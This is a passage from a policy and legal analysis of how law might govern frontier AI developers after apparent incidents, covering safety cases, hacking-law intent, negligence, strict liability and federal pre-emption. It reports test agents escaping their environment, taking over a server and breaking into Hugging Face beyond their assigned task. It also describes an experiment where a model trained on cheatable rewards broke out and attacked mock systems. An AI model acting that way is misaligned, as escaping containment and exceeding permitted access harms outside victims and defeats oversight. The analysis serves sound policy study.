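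Anthropic gave one such assurance to Casar, a member of Congress, when it told him that its production safeguards would have prevented its three incidents. Casar (2026) replied in a letter that nobody outside the company could evaluate this while it withheld the logs. A confidential filing to a regulator would solve much of the problem without informing attackers, if the regulator had staff who could understand it.

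A stronger law could require developers to meet a named standard. Companies would know what to do and could budget for it, but legislators might name the wrong standard. Anthropic is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations govern their AI, and OpenAI's governance framework also draws on it. But a certificate would be weak evidence that a criminal group couldn't steal the weights. RAND's security levels would suit a law on theft better, though someone would have to turn "stops a group with $1 million" into a test.

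The law could require developers to pass an outside security test as a condition of training or keeping a dangerous model. Anthropic reports that American and British government testers have already examined its safeguards under voluntary arrangements, and that their work materially improved its security. A similar team could try to steal a harmless dummy file from the systems that hold the weights, or check whether an environment meant to be sealed has any way out. If the team succeeds, the developer has a weakness to fix, but a failure is harder to interpret because ten testers working for three months cannot show what a thousand attackers could do in three years. The result may also be out of date within a week if the developer changes its systems.

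### Safety cases before dangerous work

The strictest option is to require a regulator to approve a developer's safety case before a high-risk training run or test. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. The developer argues that the run or test is safe and supplies the evidence, so the regulator does not have to prescribe every precaution. OpenAI now writes safety cases for its own decisions, but no outside body has to approve them.

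For a hacking test, the developer would have to argue that no agent could harm outsiders, listing the routes out of the test environment, the evidence that each is closed, and the people who can stop the test. A competent reviewer would probably have refused to let OpenAI restart its tests in July until the company could explain the takeover of its package server.

A case for a training run would also have to cover what the training rewards. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked imitation versions of other companies' systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly. The experiment used a high concentration of flawed environments, whereas Anthropic had flagged just over 10% of its production environments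 for defects of all kinds. The result still suggests that a regulator who examined only the security measures around a model would miss part of the risk.

Safety cases can be badly argued. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which resembles a safety case, did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected that a survey on the use of the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. It is encouraging that an outside reviewer could find this weakness in the written report, but METR could not reject the report, whereas a regulator with the power of approval could.

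Omissions are harder to find than weak arguments. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its February report did not treat the platforms used by outside workers as a source of risk, although the filters there were off at the time. It now rates the risk its models posed in February as low instead of very low. Reviewers who read only the company's argument had little chance of noticing the omission. They would have needed to inspect its systems or talk to its staff.

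Approval could also be slow. Anthropic (2025) tried out a written risk argument for Claude Opus 4, with METR as external reviewer. The cutoff for evidence was 20 August 2025, and Anthropic finished the report 67 days later, on 26 October. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours for a round of tests. The pilot covered a whole model, and a single test would need much less review, but a regulator still could not approve every round this way. It could instead approve a test facility and a type of test for several months, and require a new case after an escape, a takeover of a server or a major change to the models. Starting tests without approval would be easy to prove, so it would be a good basis for a fine.

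### Fixed rules and required outcomes

Schuett and colleagues point out that specific rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but can become outdated and encourage box-ticking. They also argue that the right level of detail varies by requirement, and security is a good example.

Some security duties for testing AI models are ready to become fixed rules. The law could require developers to isolate hacking tests by default, verify the isolation before each test, monitor it during the test, and keep tests suspended after an unexplained compromise. An inspector could check compliance through settings, records and interviews. These rules would not become outdated quickly, because they do not name a product or technique. The law would need an exception for research that requires internet access, and could require developers to submit a safety case to use that exception.

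An outcome standard works better for protection against theft. A statutory list of controls would soon be out of date, and attackers could read it. The law could instead require developers to stop a specified class of attacker, and a more capable class as their models become more dangerous. But an inspector cannot directly observe whether a foreign agency would fail to steal the weights, and a skilled thief may leave no trace. The regulator would have to rely on expert judgement and on having its own testers attempt thefts, both of which are expensive. A developer like the hypothetical Cedar, with one large model and modest revenue, might not be able to afford level 4. If its model is dangerous enough to need that protection, lawmakers have to choose between stopping Cedar and accepting the risk.

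Inspectors should also test controls directly, whichever kind of rule applies. The internal setting that turned off Anthropic's biological filters also turned off the related logging, so an inspector who only read the logs would have found nothing wrong. Sending one forbidden request from a contractor's account could have revealed that the filters were off.

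## Liability and a federal duty of care

A developer that has broken no AI safety law may still face prosecution or have to pay for the damage its models do. Existing law punishes hacking and lets victims of carelessness sue. But legislators wrote most of it with human wrongdoers in mind, and parts of it are hard to apply to the Hugging Face breach because no OpenAI employee is known to have wanted the agents to break in.

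### Hacking law and intent

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. A victim who loses at least $5,000 can also sue under it, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's guide *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Hugging Face's investigation probably cost more than that, and the agents plainly had no permission. The main difficulty would be showing that OpenAI intended the access.

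OpenAI had told each agent to use only its assigned flaw, which is evidence that it did not intend the break-in. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but an agent is not a legal person, and a court might not treat its reasoning as the company's state of mind. Dickinson Wright notes that an influential summary of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. That makes it easier to attribute the break-in to OpenAI, but it does not establish that OpenAI intended it.

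A prosecutor could look for an employee who knew that agents were attacking Hugging Face and let them continue. OpenAI staff knew by 5 July that agents had taken over one of the company's own servers. But according to OpenAI, nobody there connected its agents with Hugging Face until a week after the attack had ended.

An opinion article in Common Dreams calls this a potential loophole and argues that prosecutors should test it in court, because one serious prosecution could change the industry's behaviour almost overnight. But a failed prosecution might reassure developers that the loophole is real.

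Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack but did not put reasonable safeguards in place. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, since it was testing how well they could do it, so the outcome of a trial would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

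RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares the bill to making car manufacturers pay when a robber escapes in one of their cars. The comparison fits a developer whose customer misuses a model, but not the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI built and was running the agents.

### Negligence and product liability

Negligence does not require intent. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said at a congressional panel in October that a claimant generally needs to show a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury.

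If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, its best evidence of carelessness would be OpenAI's decision to resume hacking tests two days after responders found that agents controlled a server. The case for causation also looks fairly strong, because the attacking agents came from runs launched after that decision. OpenAI could reply that nobody could have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but a claimant normally has to show only that harm of that general kind was foreseeable. Another escape was foreseeable after 5 July.

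The injury might be harder to establish. In negligence cases, American courts often refuse damages for financial loss when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. Hugging Face lost private data and staff time, so it would have to persuade a court that interference with its servers counts as property damage, or rely on another kind of claim. OpenAI could also ask the court to reduce any award because of flaws in Hugging Face's own systems.

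Product liability fits the breach less well. The claimant must show that the AI system is a product and that it was defective or came without adequate warnings. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let such claims go forward against Character Technologies, a chatbot company. But product law mainly concerns goods that a company has put on the market, and most of the agents in the July attack ran on a prototype that OpenAI never planned to sell. A victim would have a better claim if the agent that broke into its systems belonged to a customer and ran on a model that OpenAI sells.

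Hawley's earlier AI LEAD Act, introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in 2025, would settle part of this by classifying AI systems as products. According to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), the bill would make developers liable when their failure to exercise reasonable care causes harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* text also has a title on unconscionable limits on liability. That could matter to business customers, since Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's terms now make them "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms can shift the cost from the developer to its customer, but they cannot remove the claims of people who never agreed to them.

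### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that others share the fault.

AB 316 would help Hugging Face in a negligence case, because OpenAI could not defend itself merely by arguing that its agents acted independently. It would help less under a hacking law that requires knowledge or intent, because OpenAI could still argue that no one at the company knew what the agents were doing. A court would have to decide whether OpenAI was restating the defence that AB 316 bars or simply disputing something the plaintiff has to prove.

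### The lawsuits and the FTC's inquiry

That question may come up in a case that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, brought against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint, which relies on AB 316 and on a state hacking law against "[k]nowingly and without permission" accessing a computer or causing someone else to access it. The wording on causing access helps LASST because OpenAI launched the agents, but LASST still has to prove knowledge. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that LASST also alleges OpenAI switched off the cyber classifiers and then supervised the agents poorly. Those allegations would be more useful in a negligence case. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

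LASST says it had to divert staff and money to explaining the breach to regulators and the public, though it does not claim that it was hacked itself. It wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. The wording of AB 316 may cause LASST trouble, because the statute refers to harm "to the plaintiff" and LASST's harm is indirect. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST's founder told Politico he decided to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not and Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. Private lawsuits discipline developers only if victims want to sue, and a victim that does business with AI companies may prefer not to.

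Public officials do not depend on the victim in the same way. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the breach, as LAist reported on 16 November. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. Eight other states sued in October under consumer-protection laws, but their case appears to concern young users and mental health, judging by a headline in The News' *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

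The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, began an inquiry into AI developers in the summer. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency is not known to have taken any further steps.

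The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested in September that developers should be liable for any harm when agents they instruct in security tests hack someone. That sounds like liability without proof of carelessness. If the FTC brought its own case, it would still have to show that a company had treated people unfairly or deceived them. That would be easier if the developer had advertised safeguards it did not use.

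### Strict liability: blasting and wild animals

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to activities that stay dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, gives the example of blasting with dynamite, which mines and tunnels need but always carries some risk that debris will land in the wrong place. He argues that advanced AI poses a similar risk to computer systems, one that no safeguard fully removes.

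Under this rule, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI's agents broke in and what the break-in cost. It would not need to know who approved the restart on 7 July, and jurors would not have to decide what a reasonable test environment looks like. Porcaro also expects the prospect of heavy damages to improve safeguards more than voluntary meetings do. He concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the rule for activities that threaten injury or property damage, and that data theft may not qualify.

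Another weakness of the comparison with blasting is that this test could have been run with much less danger, since proper isolation would probably have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face. Strict liability fits better where the developer cannot isolate the system, for example when customers let agents work on the open internet.

The law on dangerous animals is a closer comparison in some ways, and Hindustan Times ran an article on whether AI labs resemble the owners of such animals. Under the traditional common-law rule, someone who keeps a tiger is strictly liable if it escapes and mauls a neighbour, even if the cage was good. The owner of an ordinary dog is strictly liable only after learning that this particular dog is dangerous. OpenAI's agents had already reached the internet in May and taken over a server by 5 July. A court that applied the rule for dogs could therefore hold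 OpenAI strictly liable for the July attack without deciding that every frontier model is inherently dangerous.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues for treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous activities. He also addresses the most serious objection to relying on lawsuits, which is that a developer cannot pay for a large enough disaster.

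### Harms too large to pay for

Suppose a developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion in damage. The average cost to society is $5 billion a year. But if the developer could pay at most $500 billion before going bankrupt, its own average cost is only $500 million a year, so it has too little reason to spend on prevention.

Weil proposes charging developers for part of the missing risk earlier, when a model causes a smaller harm that could have become a catastrophe. A court would award punitive damages on top of compensation, even if nobody acted maliciously. In the example, $4.5 billion a year is missing, so if three such near misses happened in an average year, each would have to cost the developer an extra $1.5 billion. The logic is sound, but the court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and experts would disagree widely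 about it.

Compulsory insurance is another answer, which Weil also supports. The October panel discussed a scheme based on the Price-Anderson Act, under which American nuclear operators buy private insurance, share the cost of a larger accident and have their total liability capped. An insurer could charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them, which would influence their conduct before anyone was harmed. But the panel's experts warned that AI risks are hard to price, because the technology changes quickly and a flaw shared by several companies' systems could lead to many claims at once. A shared pool would also be small, because there are few frontier developers. A cap would make insurance easier to sell but leave the public to bear losses above it.

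### Tracing the harm

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the victim still has to identify who caused the harm. Even OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' work at Hugging Face. It would be even harder to show which of several chatbots had helped someone make a weapon.

At present a developer can comply with SB 53 and still leave an injured company unaware that it has a claim. Legislators could require developers to log what their agents do and to notify victims, and could let courts presume that a developer caused the harm if it failed to keep the logs.

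### Useful work and open weights

Critics also fear that liability would discourage valuable research. Reason argues that the AI LEAD Act would make developers spend time and money on precautions instead of on maintaining America's lead in AI. RedState makes a similar point about competition with China. Strict liability does not necessarily stop an activity, since mines still use dynamite despite it. But a developer that had to pay for all the harm its models did, while others enjoyed much of the benefit, might hold back some models that society would be better off having.

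The effect on hacking tests is a particular worry, because these tests show how dangerous a model is. A developer might run fewer of them if it had to pay every time a model escaped. But it would also have to pay for harm caused by a model it released without testing, which would give it a reason to keep testing. Strict liability for tests alone would not provide that reason, so it would be a mistake.

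Liability rules are harder to write for open-weight models. McCabe reports in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that companies warn open-source models make it difficult to assign responsibility, and the October panel gave the example of a model that several parties have modified. If the original developer had to pay for everything anyone later did with its weights, few companies would publish any. Porcaro suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly liable, so that the victim can recover the whole loss from either. This works well if a business runs the model, but badly if a criminal with no money runs it at home.

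A compromise would be to hold the publisher to reasonable care at release, including a check for dangerous abilities, and to hold whoever runs the model afterwards strictly liable. Neither rule would have much effect on a foreign developer with no assets in the United States.

### The Senate's draft duty of care

A federal duty of care could apply before anyone is harmed. In September, Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* described a draft that would require the most advanced developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators were Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They also wanted to let the government block some releases, subject to a challenge in federal court.

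Four days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. The duty would therefore resemble negligence, but officials could enforce it without waiting for an injured company to sue.

These terms came from Senate aides and lobbyists, not from a published bill, and all were still under negotiation. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the measure in mid-September. In November, Cruz still hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. That suggests the talks had not produced a bill that could pass in 2026.

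The draft's usefulness would depend on what counts as a catastrophe. Cruz said he aimed to address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which leaves out hacking. A definition based on the scale of damage could also miss the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic is lobbying for a separate bill that would let the government block a release only if it risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The duty would also need to cover internal tests, since a prototype that a company never intends to sell may not be a "product".

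### Reasonable or adequate?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants federal law to require that a developer's safety practices adequately address the risks. A requirement that those practices be "reasonable" can demand less. AISI defended its open internet access and disabled classifiers in July as common practice in the field, and a developer could defend a leaky test environment the same way. But common practice is not a complete defence. In 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying radios, although most of the industry did without them.

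ARI wants the government to set the standards, but it would not give companies immunity from lawsuits for complying with them. It also wants the government to check compliance itself until a reliable market in private auditors exists. Government standards would give developers clearer instructions than a general duty of care, which they might not fully understand until a court ruled against one of them.

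Under an adequacy standard, a strict regulator might conclude that no developer's practices were adequate for the most capable models, because nobody yet knows how to align a model reliably. The standard would then work as a ban. Some people would welcome that result, but Congress ought to make that choice openly. The problem is smaller for test environments, since developers already know how to isolate a dangerous workload.

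### What federal law would do to state law

A valid federal statute overrides any state law that conflicts with it. This is called pre-emption, and Congress can decide its scope. It can set a floor, which lets states impose stricter requirements, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so.

The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). It would most clearly block the stronger rules that Governor Newsom proposed in November. Its effect on Illinois's audit requirement is less clear, because the requirement has already been enacted but does not take effect until 2028. The bill would preserve generally applicable law, so ordinary negligence claims should survive.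 AB 316 probably would too, because it removes a defence and does not require developers to report or audit anything.

In November Representative Trahan proposed a floor instead. More protective state laws would stand, and weaker ones would give way.

| Proposal | Main duty | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|
| Senate draft (September) | Take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic risks | States could not enforce their own laws on certain model risks |
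| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Plan for severe risks, report incidents, accept independent review | No new state duties in three areas |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's outline | The same, with wider reporting and audits of AI that improves itself | Only weaker state laws give way |
| ARI | Meet government standards that make safety practices adequate | Narrow pre-emption, and only if the federal law is strong |

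Industry prefers one national standard. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, though Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The association's president, Matt Schruers, worries most about small businesses that have to follow conflicting rules. That concern has little to do with frontier developers, which are few and rich. The California, New York and Illinois laws also share the same thresholds. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects to a proposed three-year ban on state rules. Keith reports that he told the same panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

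The federal government and the states may be able to divide responsibility. Fiefia would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while the states keep matters such as fraud and children's safety. The National Governors Association took a similar position on 22 November, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Khan's warning about overriding state laws before federal rules are working would still apply.

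President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. In July the FTC sought comment on a statement that federal regulation implicitly overrides some state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replies that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state law. An executive order is not a statute, so the administration would need to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law.

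Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They could pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but they would normally need four Republican senators to end debate in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI, and his administration's legislative framework calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

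On 4 December, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers had not agreed whether federal rules should override state ones, or which core ideas should be in a final bill. Trump might only sign a law that overrides more state rules than Trahan's outline does, and some Democrats who want strong federal duties might not accept that trade.
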